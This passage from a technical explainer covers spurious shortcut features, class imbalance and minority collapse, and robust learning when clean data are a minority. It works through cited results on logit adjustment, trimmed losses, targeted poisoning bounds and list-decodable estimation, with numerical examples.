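Average test error fell on all three as the models grew, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. The large models fitted every minority training example but did poorly on new minority examples.

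Sagawa and colleagues also varied the synthetic data. When the groups were equally large, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. As the majority's share rose, increasing the model's size did more harm. A larger size did harm only if the shortcut was also informative enough compared with the core feature, and it did no harm when they replaced the shortcut with noise. The synthetic core feature consisted of 100 noisy numbers that are together as informative as x in the bird example, so the measured 55 percent can be compared with the calculated 58 percent, and the two are close. Neither the simulation nor the calculation shows a sharp threshold.

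### Why the shortcut usually comes first

A network can also fail to learn the core feature without memorizing anything, because learning a shortcut first weakens the training signal for other features. With logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training, that factor is about ½ for every example.

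Suppose the network then learns the background and nothing else, until its predicted probabilities match the label frequencies in the training data. It gives the right label a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 on majority examples, so each of them now pulls with a strength of only (1 − ρ)/2. Each minority example pulls with a strength of (1 + ρ)/2, but there are fewer of them. The two groups pull the background weight equally hard in opposite directions, so it stops changing. Both still pull towards the bird, but their combined strength has fallen from ½ to

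(1 − ρ²)/2.

The pull falls to 36 percent of its starting value at ρ = 0.8, 4 percent at ρ = 0.98 and 0.4 percent at ρ = 0.998.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this effect can prevent a network from learning a rule it would otherwise learn. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is 1 when the first two numbers differ (exclusive or, XOR). The third number is the shortcut and equals the label except in the minority group. The remaining numbers are random.

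The network has one hidden layer and trains by stochastic gradient descent on new examples at every step, so memorization is not a factor. Earlier work had shown that, without the shortcut, such a network learns XOR when the number of examples is about d times some power of log d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers the case in which the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. After training on enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, the network has learned the shortcut instead. Its accuracy tends to 100 percent on the majority group and zero on the minority group, and so to 50 percent on a balanced target distribution.

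The proof tracks how the weights change during training. The third number predicts the label by itself, so its weights start growing almost at once. Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts anything alone, so the XOR weights get an initial push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both sets of weights grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut weights are much larger. Once the shortcut weights are large enough, most examples have a low loss and the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

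Having many minority examples does not prevent this collapse. If the minority share is 1/(log d)², for example, the theorem applies even though every training step includes more than d minority examples. With a fixed number of examples per step, this kind of collapse depends on the minority share and on how long training lasts.

The theorem does not imply that the network would never learn XOR with more training, and it does not cover a minority share that stays constant as d grows. In simulations with d = 100, the network did eventually learn XOR when the constant share was large enough, though it never fully forgot the shortcut. For a single idealized neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the XOR weight grows after the shortcut has settled. Written in terms of ρ, it is

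growth rate = ½(1 − ρ²) × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The first factor is the weakened pull described above. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes about 5 times as long to overtake the shortcut when the minority share is 1 percent as when it is 10 percent, and about 32 times as long when it is 0.1 percent. Learning slows continuously as the minority share shrinks and stops only at ρ = 1, but if training time is fixed, the slowdown can look like a threshold.

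In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on unlimited new data with a shortcut that was simpler than the core feature. As the majority share rose, the time needed to learn the core feature changed little up to a certain point, then suddenly increased. Even at a share of 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. Shortcuts nearly as complex as the core feature also slowed learning. When training data were limited, slower learning was accompanied by lower final accuracy, so training for longer may not be enough in practice.

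### Are shortcuts always learned faster?

On Waterbirds, a network seems to learn the background before the bird. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, split each training image into bird and background and measured a 50-layer network's response to each part during training. For landbirds in front of land, the response to the background settled much earlier than the response to the bird.

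Their theory, however, requires a condition. In a simplified model of a wide network, Fazla and Hashemi give each feature a strength and prove that the shortcut dominates early in training if

ρ × (strength of the shortcut) > strength of the core feature.

The original condition uses 2 × majority share − 1, which equals ρ here. It holds above ρ = 0.5 if the shortcut is twice as strong as the core feature, and fails at every ρ if the shortcut is weaker than the core feature. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), the shortcut likewise almost entirely determines the network's early output on most majority examples only when the majority group is large enough and the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature.

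There are also direct counterexamples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment with two shortcuts, in which the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly in the early phase. Qiu and colleagues used *staircase functions*, which build up from simple terms to complex ones, so that each term a network learns helps it learn the next. They found that the network learned the simple terms of the core feature while it was still learning the shortcut.

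So the claim holds for shortcuts that are simple, strong and frequent, but not for all shortcuts. This matters for methods that identify minority examples by their high loss early in training. Qiu and colleagues show that these methods can fail completely when a network learns both features together.

### When imbalance helps

Learning a shortcut first can sometimes help a network find the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on lists of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as a success if the network ever correctly classified all 2,048 test examples, which were all examples that the shortcut got wrong.

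| Majority share | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer networks in the table have one attention head (a unit that combines information from different positions in the list), and the two-layer networks have two per layer. Imbalanced training data hurt the smaller networks, as expected, but the larger networks did worst when trained on balanced data, which contain no shortcut.

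Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has fitted the majority examples, their gradients shrink and the minority examples gain influence. At a majority share of 90 percent, the minority gradient was about 17 times as large as the majority gradient in the two-layer networks. But it was also about 9 times as large in the one-layer networks, which never escaped the shortcut. Because the majority group is nine times as large, the two groups' total gradients cancel at that ratio. Strong minority gradients therefore aren't enough to explain how a network escapes the shortcut, and Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

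The task may also be unusually favorable. The largest number is part of the sum, so learning whether it is odd could be a step towards the true rule, whereas a background is not part of a bird. When Chou and Hoang used a stronger penalty on large weights, 15 of the 21 successful two-layer runs at a 90 percent share later fell back to near-shortcut performance. The highest share they tested still left about 1,600 minority examples, so the results provide little evidence about shares close to one.

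### Regularization and simple features

The order of learning can't explain every case of reliance on a shortcut, because models also rely on shortcuts in regression problems with an exact solution. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study *ridge regression*, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they keep an input's background but replace its core part with one from an unrelated input, such as a truck in place of a boat. They then compute how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

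Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, the model's reliance on the shortcut is zero on average. Reliance rises as the penalty strength λ increases from zero, then falls when λ is large enough to shrink all outputs. Under certain assumptions and with enough data, the λ with the lowest test error on data like the training set lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes λ on such data will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut.

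Bombari and Mondelli's bound on a model's reliance on a shortcut grows as the shortcut becomes simpler or more strongly correlated with the core feature. They call a shortcut simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a uniformly blue background. A penalty on the weights pushes the model toward such shortcuts because a small weight on a large, consistent pattern can change the output a lot. Even without explicit regularization (λ = 0), very large random-feature models behave like ridge regression with a positive penalty, so they can also rely on shortcuts.

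Reliance changes smoothly in this analysis, but accuracy need not. Suppose the bird feature is 1 or −1 and always correct, the background feature is 2 or −2, λ is 0.1 and data are unlimited. The regression predicts the label as a weighted sum of the two features, and its sign gives the class. Solving for the weights gives:

| Shifted fraction ρ | Contribution of the bird | Contribution of the background | Accuracy on the minority group |
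|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 100% |
| 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 100% |
| 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0% |

The contributions cross at about ρ = 0.964, where target accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent. If the bird were sometimes hard to recognize, the model would misclassify some minority examples at a lower ρ and others at a higher one, so accuracy would fall gradually. The same gradual change inside a model can therefore cause either a sudden or a gradual loss of accuracy, depending on how much the examples differ.

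### Label noise breaks the link between familiar and shifted accuracy

Models that are more accurate on new examples from their training distribution are usually also more accurate on a different distribution. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this relation can reverse when models memorize wrong labels. They trained more than 400 networks to recognize objects in satellite images, using data in which geographic region was artificially correlated with the label and so served as a shortcut. They then tested the networks on data without this correlation. When the training labels were correct, the two accuracies rose together. When the label-noise rate was 0.5, the networks that fitted every training label showed a negative relation, with higher accuracy on the training distribution accompanying lower accuracy on the test distribution. Among networks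 that did not fit all the noisy labels, the relation was still positive, though weaker.

The relation also reversed for handwritten digits whose color correlated with the label, but only at higher noise levels. The shortcut alone did not reverse the relation in either data set.

Wrong labels have this effect because the core feature can't predict them. To fit them, a model has to put weight on *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. These weights have little effect on accuracy while the nuisance features vary as they did in training, but they can change many predictions when those features shift together. A simple shortcut can make the problem worse, because a model that ignores the more complex core features in effect treats them as nuisance features too.

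For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error after such a shift. Suppose the classifier puts a weight of size M on each of k nuisance features, and the shift moves each of them by γ on average against the sign of its weight, with independent random variation of standard deviation σ. If the classifier's scores for the inputs it assigns to one class are at most C, and C is no larger than kMγ, the shift changes its prediction on each of these inputs with a probability of at least

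1 − exp(−k(Mγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

The bound rises steeply as the classifier uses more nuisance features. With M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, it is 0 for 40 nuisance features, 22 percent for 50 and 99 percent for 100. The formula does not include ρ, so the bound has no fixed threshold in ρ.

More data can make the problem worse because, at a constant noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, increasing the training set raised accuracy on familiar data with or without label noise. It also raised accuracy after the shift when the labels were correct, but lowered it when some were wrong.

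## When some classes almost vanish from the training data

Class frequency can mislead a classifier in the same way as a shortcut. If 99 percent of the training examples belong to one of two classes, a classifier that always predicts that class is 99 percent accurate in training but only 50 percent accurate on a target distribution where both classes are equally common. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) calls such a change in class proportions *label shift* if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The mild label shifts that Khorasani and colleagues tested did almost no harm, but with much larger ones, a classifier may never predict one of the classes.

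If the clean examples are split evenly between two classes and all the shifted examples come from the first, the second class makes up the same share of the training set as the minority group in the bird example. A 99-to-1 class ratio therefore again corresponds to ρ = 0.98.

### Correct probabilities and wrong decisions

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input x belongs to class y:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x).

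Consider an input that is 20 times as likely to occur in the rare class as in the common one. On the balanced target distribution, the odds that it belongs to the rare class are 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. In the training data, the odds are 20 to 99, a probability of 17 percent. A model that has learned the training probabilities perfectly therefore chooses the common class.

The total effect can be as large as the background's in the bird example, because the class proportions add the same constant, ln 99, to the log-odds. If x again follows a normal distribution in each class, with mean 1 in the rare class, −1 in the common one and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold moves from 0 to 2.3. The error rate becomes 90 percent on the rare class and 0.05 percent on the common one.

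Unlike reliance on a background, this bias is easy to remove if both sets of class proportions are known:

P_target(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) × P_target(y) / P_train(y).

For the input above, dividing 17 percent by 0.01 and 83 percent by 0.99 restores the odds of 20 to 1. In the example with two normal distributions, the threshold returns to 0 and the error rate on both classes returns to 16 percent.

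Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) applied this correction to trained classifiers in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They also estimated unknown target proportions from unlabeled target inputs, by alternately correcting the predictions and averaging them to update the proportions. *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called *logit adjustment*, which corrects a network's class scores (logits). For a balanced target, it subtracts the logarithm of each class's training proportion from that class's score. The same adjustment can go into the loss, so that the network learns scores suited to the balanced target.

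### Limits of the correction

The correction assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in the training distribution. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) identifies calibration as a necessary condition for unbiased results. But classifiers are often overconfident, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. If a network doubles all the log-odds in the example with two normal distributions, it also doubles the bias towards the common class, and the correction removes only half of that bias. The threshold is then 1.15 instead of 0, and the error rate on the rare class is still 56 percent. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore proposes estimating the bias from the model's own predictions instead of the class counts.

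Even a well-calibrated model may have learned too little about a rare class. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. With logit adjustment and additional data augmentation, accuracy was 62.4 percent on the most common classes and 26.1 percent on the rarest. Adding a sampling method that draws all classes equally often raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4 percent. But it lowered accuracy on the most common classes to 48.7 percent and overall accuracy from 47.2 to 45.0 percent, because logit adjustment and balanced sampling together correct for the same imbalance twice.

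Correcting the class proportions can't make up for missing examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that when a rare class has only a few training images, it is hard to generalize to new images of that class, and the class's features remain widely scattered.

### The layer-peeled model

Logit adjustment adds the same amount to the scores of two equally rare classes, so it can't separate them if the network gives both the same score for every input. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* that ordinary training can produce these identical scores.

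The last layer of a network computes the score of class k as wₖ·h, where h is the input's feature vector, produced by the earlier layers, and wₖ is the weight vector of the class. The *layer-peeled model* keeps the last layer and replaces all the earlier ones with free variables. Each training example i of class k has its own feature vector hₖᵢ, which the optimization can choose directly:

minimize the average cross-entropy loss over all wₖ and hₖᵢ,
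subject to average ‖wₖ‖² ≤ E_W and average ‖hₖᵢ‖² ≤ E_H.

Cross-entropy is the logistic loss extended to several classes. The second average gives every class equal weight, however many examples it has. The two limits stand in for weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Fang and colleagues derive the model heuristically, not rigorously.

In this model, the optimization can give any example any features within the length limit, so no image is hard to recognize. If two classes become indistinguishable, the loss and the limits are the cause.

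Fang and colleagues prove that every best solution is symmetric when all K classes have the same number of examples. All examples of a class have the same feature vector, which points in the same direction as the class's weight vector. The K weight vectors have equal lengths, and the angle between any two of them is as large as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1). For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and for ten it is about 96. Earlier experiments had found this arrangement in networks trained for a long time on balanced data. It is known as *neural collapse*, though it does not involve a loss of accuracy.

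### How rare classes merge

Suppose there are K_A common classes with n_A examples each and K_B rare classes with n_B each. The *imbalance ratio* is R = n_A/n_B. A rare class contributes only n_B of the N terms in the average loss. Because the lengths of the vectors are limited, spreading the common classes apart reduces the loss more than separating the rare ones from each other. In *minority collapse*, the weight vectors of all the rare classes become identical.

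Fang and colleagues prove that the difference between any two rare classes' weight vectors tends to zero as R goes to infinity. They leave open whether the vectors become equal at a finite R, but they give numerical evidence that this happens. They solved a convex version of the problem, which has the same minimum if the feature vectors have at least 2K coordinates. The angle between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank as R increased and reached zero at a finite ratio, which was lower when the limits E_W and E_H were tighter.

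Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, prove a finite threshold for a closely related model, which penalizes the squared lengths of the vectors instead of limiting them. If λ is the geometric mean of the penalty strengths on weights and features, the rare classes merge when

λ ≥ √n_B / N, or equivalently R ≥ (1/K_A) × [1/(λ√n_B) − K_B].

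The first inequality compares two effects of slightly separating merged rare classes. The separation reduces the average loss at a rate of √n_B/N and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. If λ is larger, the classes stay merged.

For five common classes and five rare ones with 100 examples each, the formula gives:

| Penalty λ | Examples per common class at the threshold | Imbalance ratio R | Shifted fraction ρ |
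|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 300 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.0005 | 3,900 | 39 | 0.95 |
| 0.00005 | 39,900 | 399 | 0.995 |

The last column assumes that the clean examples are balanced and the shifted ones come only from the common classes. Weaker regularization moves the breakdown much closer to ρ = 1, but at any fixed λ, adding enough examples from the common classes still merges the rare ones.

How the penalty λ changes with the size of the training set, N, determines whether the fraction or the number of rare examples matters. If λ = c/N for a constant c, the rare classes merge when n_B is at most c², whatever the imbalance ratio. Hong and Ling prove that under this scaling, with R fixed and c below √n_B, the solution approaches the symmetric arrangement as all the classes grow, but only at a rate of 1/log N.

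Hong and Ling tested the threshold by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. At λ = 0.005 and with 100 images in each of five rare classes, the rare classes merged when the common classes had about 300 images each, as predicted. The theory also predicted that all ten classes would merge at 1,392 images per common class, but this happened with fewer. To match the theory, they penalized the last-layer features directly and turned off ordinary weight decay, so the experiment is weaker evidence of where the threshold lies in normal training.

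### Minority collapse in trained networks

Fang and colleagues used ordinary weight decay in their experiments with VGG and ResNet image classifiers. They kept three, five or seven of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST at full size, with 5,000 or 6,000 images each, and reduced the others. The rare classes' weight vectors merged once R was large enough, and they merged at a smaller R when more classes were common.

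For a 13-layer VGG network with seven common classes, the model closely matched the ratio at which the vectors merged. As expected, increasing the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.005 lowered this ratio. But the calculation used E_W and E_H values from the trained networks, so it could not have predicted the ratio before training.

In ResNet-18 with seven common classes, the weight vectors merged completely only at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and R = 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST. At these ratios, each rare class had just one or two images, too few for a network trained from scratch to learn much about the class anyway.

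A separate experiment gave each rare class of Fashion-MNIST six images and each common class either six or 6,000. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower with 6,000, although the network had lost no information about them. The table gives test accuracies at R = 1,000, where ρ is between 0.997 and 0.999. Its second column is 1/K_B, the highest possible average accuracy on the rare classes if they have merged, because the network can then do no better than guess among them.

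| Network and number of common classes | Ceiling if rare classes merge | Rare classes | Rare classes, oversampled | All classes | All classes, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 3 | 14.3% | 15.3% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 58.3% |
| VGG-11, 5 | 20.0% | 20.3% | 57.2% | 57.6% | 76.2% |
| VGG-11, 7 | 33.3% | 17.0% | 30.5% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-18, 3 | 14.3% | 30.7% | 37.9% | 50.9% | 55.9% |
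| ResNet-18, 5 | 20.0% | 34.3% | 53.5% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18, 7 | 33.3% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

With three or five common classes, VGG-11 was close to the ceiling, as one would expect if its rare classes had almost merged. ResNet-18 was well above the ceiling, so it could still partly tell its rare classes apart. With seven common classes, both networks fell below the ceiling. Fang and colleagues found that networks at this ratio assigned many rare images to common classes. Logit adjustment might have reduced this bias, but the experiment does not show how much of the error it would have removed.

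If a network classifies five common classes perfectly but cannot tell five rare ones apart, its average accuracy on a balanced target can be 60 percent, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 20 percent.

### Oversampling and class-averaged losses

The oversampled columns show results for the remedy Fang and colleagues tested, which repeats every rare example w times. In the layer-peeled model, this has the same effect as having w × n_B different examples, and w = R restores the symmetric arrangement. In the trained networks, increasing w also widened the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors. But test accuracy was never highest at w = 1,000, the rate that fully balances the classes, probably because a thousand copies of six images still contain only six different images. The table reports the highest test accuracy among four rates, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would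 if the rate had to be chosen in advance.

Averaging the loss within each class, and then across classes, gives every class equal weight without copying any images. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that this loss leads to the symmetric arrangement at any imbalance ratio, provided every class has at least one example and all weight and feature vectors have length 1. They know of no such proof for logit adjustment in the loss.

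Li and colleagues confirmed the result in networks trained with imbalance ratios of up to 100. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, the average cosine between a class's mean feature vector and another class's weight vector was −0.109, close to the theoretical −0.111. With a related loss averaged over all examples in the ordinary way, the cosines between classes ranged from about −0.3 for the most common classes to 0.1 for the rarest, so the rare classes had moved closer together but had not merged. These measurements describe the training data and the weights. Fang and colleagues' oversampling results suggest that a symmetric arrangement need not give the best accuracy on new images.

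Minority collapse can also occur in networks without a classification layer. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves this for contrastive learning, which trains features by pulling examples of the same class together and pushing examples of different classes apart. The proof shows that collapse happens whenever each rare class's share of the data is below a certain threshold, but it may also happen at higher shares.

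Class averaging also fails when a class has no training examples. Li and colleagues prove that the weight vectors of all such classes merge, because the training data contain nothing that distinguishes one absent class from another.

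## What can be recovered when clean data are the minority

Empirical risk minimization weights every training example equally, however badly it fits. Robust training methods ignore or discount the examples that fit worst, which can protect a model while clean examples are the majority. Once clean examples are a minority, the same training data may be compatible with several target distributions. A learner then has to return more than one answer or use extra information to choose. Most of the theory assumes an adversary who can choose the shifted examples arbitrarily. Natural shifts are often easier to handle, though some are just as hard.

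### Ignoring examples that fit badly

Suppose a model must predict the same number for all five of the earlier observations, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8,000. Squared error is lowest at their mean, which the outlier dominates. The *trimmed loss* adds up only the h smallest squared errors. With h = 4, the best prediction is 5.5, the mean of the first four observations. The fifth has no influence, however large it is.

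Okuno and Yagishita note that for linear regression on N examples, trimming raises the breakdown point from 1/N to (N − h + 1)/N, where h is the number of examples kept. This works only if h is more than about half of N, so the breakdown point cannot go much above one half. If h = 2 and the observations are 4, 5, 6, 8,000 and 8,000, the prediction is 8,000, because the two outliers are identical and fitting them gives a trimmed loss of zero.

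Other losses reduce the influence of a bad fit gradually. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* measures the mismatch between the data and an assumed error distribution in a way that limits what any one example can contribute. If the assumed distribution is normal, an example with error r pulls on the model in proportion to r times

weight = exp(−βr² / (2σ²)),

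where σ is the typical size of an error, which the method estimates along with the network. At β = 0, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary least squares. At β = 0.5, an error of one σ has a weight of 0.78, an error of three σ has 0.11 and an error of five σ has 0.002.

The paper's breakdown point of 50 percent holds in large samples for every β above 0 and up to 1, if the good data follow the assumed model. It applies to regression networks and does not necessarily hold for classifiers. A loss can grow more slowly than squared error and still not be robust. Absolute error, for example, still grows without limit, and its breakdown point in regression is zero if outliers can have extreme inputs.

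Robust losses alone did not stop networks from fitting the outliers, so Okuno and Yagishita add a penalty on how sharply the fitted function varies. They prove that this variation stays finite with up to N − h outliers, though finite variation does not imply accurate predictions. Their experiments used h = 0.9N, so the proof covers outliers in up to 10 percent of the data.

Trimming the worst-fitting examples may remove the ones most useful for training a classifier. If a shortcut agrees with the label in 90 percent of the training images and a network has learned the shortcut, the images it fits worst are the other 10 percent, which are the evidence against the shortcut. Trimming can also remove clean examples when ρ is above one half and the classifier has adapted to the shifted examples, because the clean examples then have the highest losses.

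### Why one half is the limit

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) point out in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that if half the data are fake and differ from the real half only in their mean, nothing in the data shows which mean is right.

The argument also applies to classifiers. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 scans from each of two clinics, with no record of which clinic each scan came from. The clinics see the same kinds of scan but always give opposite diagnoses. The learner receives the same data whichever clinic matches the target distribution, so its accuracies in the two cases add up to 100 percent, as with the birds and backgrounds at ρ = 1. At least one of the two accuracies is therefore 50 percent or lower.

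When ρ exceeds one half, an adversary has more examples than it needs to imitate the clean data once. At ρ = 0.8, it can build four imitations, so the training set can consist of five equally large groups, each with its own rule.

Natural shifts often lack this kind of consistency, but one can be as hard as an adversary if the shifted examples follow a coherent rule that conflicts with the target's. Labels drawn uniformly at random support no alternative rule, so the right label can remain the most common one at every ρ below 1. But if every wrong label is the same wrong class, the shifted examples are a perfect imitation, and accuracy fails at ρ = 1/2, as it does against an adversary. The displaced classes from earlier (μ = 1, Δ = 2) are a milder case, because the shifted data have a consistent threshold of their own.

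### Guarantees that fail before one half

An adversary can do much more damage below one half if it knows which input the classifier will face. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an adversary who sees the training set and one test example, and then replaces up to a share η of the training examples. The error is the probability that such an attack succeeds on a random test example. If some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the best achievable error is proportional to

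dη,

where d is the class's VC dimension, the measure of richness used earlier.

A simple case shows where the product comes from. Let η be 1 percent and d be 10. Suppose nine rare inputs each make up 2 percent of the data, one common input makes up the rest, and any combination of labels is possible. When the test input is rare, the adversary reverses half of that input's training labels, which uses the whole budget of 1 percent. The labels are now evenly split, so the learner can only guess. The rare inputs make up 18 percent of test examples, so the error is about 9 percent, or (d − 1)η.

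The adversary needs to create the same local symmetry as in the two clinics, but only around one input. A natural shift produces a single training set for all test inputs, so with the same 1 percent of wrong labels it could make only one of the nine rare inputs ambiguous, which adds about 1 percentage point of error. The dη rate is therefore a poor forecast of the error an untargeted shift will cause. It also gives no useful guarantee for a large network, whose d can easily exceed 1/η.

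The situation is worse when no hypothesis is perfect. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that the best achievable excess error (the error beyond that of the best hypothesis) is then of order

√(dη),

up to logarithmic factors and never more than 1. With d = 10 and η = 0.01, dη is 0.10 and √(dη) is 0.32, though both rates leave out constants.

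Their explanation uses a coin. The learner sees many tosses and has to predict one more, while the adversary knows that toss and can change a share η of the others. A deterministic learner switches its prediction from "tails" to "heads" when the share of heads reaches some threshold. If the coin is fair, that share is usually so close to one half that changing a few tosses moves it across the threshold. The adversary can therefore make the learner wrong nearly every time, compared with half the time without an attack.

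A randomized learner can switch gradually from predicting tails to predicting heads. At η = 0.01, suppose its probability of predicting heads rises from about 0 to about 1 as the observed share of heads goes from 40 to 60 percent. The adversary can move that share by only one percentage point in either direction, which changes the prediction probability by about five points. A more gradual switch would reduce the adversary's influence, but the learner would then make more mistakes on clearly biased coins. The best compromise gives an extra error of about √η. With d coins, each coin supplies only 1/d of the tosses, so an adversary who targets one coin can change a share dη of that coin's tosses, and the extra error becomes about √(dη).

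Chornomaz and colleagues achieve this rate with a learner that picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as training error rises. More data do not remove the excess error, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which an adversary can force an error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

Guarantees can also fail early when the clean data are themselves varied. In distributed training, several machines, called workers, hold separate data. Each sends a server its gradient, the direction in which it would change the model, and the server combines them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that the honest workers' gradients differ from their average by a limited amount:

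average squared difference ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average gradient)².

They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once the share of adversarial workers reaches

1 / (2 + B²).

This is one half at B = 0, one third at B = 1 and one quarter at B² = 2. The proof again compares two cases that the server cannot distinguish. A group of unusual workers could be adversaries or honest workers with unusual data.

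In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest workers trained a logistic regression on MNIST, each with images of only one digit. Adversarial workers sent gradients with the sign reversed, and the server combined all the gradients with one of four robust methods, including the median and the trimmed mean. All four methods failed to converge once there were four or more adversarial workers, which put the adversarial share above one quarter. The researchers say tight values of G and B are hard to find, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training can fail well before the adversarial share reaches one half than it is a test of the exact formula.

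Data from a worker who holds the only examples of the digit seven are like a rare class in an ordinary training set. A method that discards data that look unusual may discard either, whether the other unusual data come from an adversary or a faulty scanner.

### Returning several candidates

When clean examples are a minority, a learner may still be able to produce a short list of answers, with a guarantee only that at least one is accurate. This is called *list-decodable learning*. If c = 1 − ρ is the clean share, the list typically needs about 1/c entries, because the training set can hold up to 1/c separate groups of that size.

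Charikar and colleagues explain why such a list can exist even when an adversary supplies the rest of the data. Bad data that resemble the clean data can bias the answer only a little, and an algorithm can separate bad data that differ a lot because they form their own groups. Their algorithm minimizes a loss over all the data and, if the minimum loss is too high, removes the points responsible.

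When estimating the mean of a distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the guaranteed error is of order σ/√c, up to logarithmic factors. At c = 0.05 that is about 4.5σ, ignoring constants, so even a good candidate can be far from the true mean. If two classes are centered two standard deviations apart, as in several examples above, an error of this size in a class mean could make the resulting classifier useless.

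Charikar and colleagues have similar results for fitting certain families of probability distributions, separating mixtures and finding groups in networks. When a data set is a mixture of several ordinary distributions, their method can separate them if the means are about σ/√c apart. For k components of similar size, this nearly matches the best efficient methods that assume every component is well behaved. Allowing the rest of the data to be adversarial therefore requires almost no extra separation, so in this problem a natural shift of this kind is not much easier to handle than an adversary once the learner may return a list.

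A longer list can give a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Earlier methods returned a number of candidates proportional to 1/c, the best of which had an error of order √(log(1/c)). No list whose length is polynomial in 1/c can do better. Chen and colleagues prove that an error of at most ε requires, and is possible with, a list of length

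L = exp(constant × log²(1/c) / ε²).

The length does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows extremely fast as ε shrinks. With c = 0.05 and the constant set to 1 for illustration, L is about 7,900 for ε = 1 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for ε = 0.5.

Choosing from such a long list takes few trusted examples. The number needed grows only as log(L)/ε², which is about 144 for ε = 0.5 if the constants are again 1. Estimating the mean from trusted examples alone would take about d/ε² of them in d dimensions, or 40,000 when d is 10,000. However, the algorithm's guarantee requires a number of untrusted examples that is exponential in L, and e⁷⁹⁰⁰ is already far larger than any real data set. The result shows that a large, mostly corrupted sample can contain precise information about a mean, but it does not provide a practical way to extract it.

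### Choosing with a trusted set

Charikar and colleagues use the term *semi-verified learning* for learning from untrusted data with the help of a small trusted set. They note that about log M trusted examples are enough to choose among M candidates.

To see what this could mean for a classifier, suppose that 5 percent of the training data are clean and that some method has produced 20 candidate classifiers, at least one of them good. Each candidate's error on k trusted examples is an estimate of its target error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any of the M estimates is off by more than t is at most 2M e^(−2kt²). Setting this to δ gives

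k = ln(2M/δ) / (2t²).

For M = 20, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is about 334. The candidate with the lowest estimated error then has a true error at most 0.2 above that of the best candidate. If the good classifier has an error of 5 percent, the selected one has at most 25 percent. This guarantee requires that the trusted examples were not used to produce the candidates.

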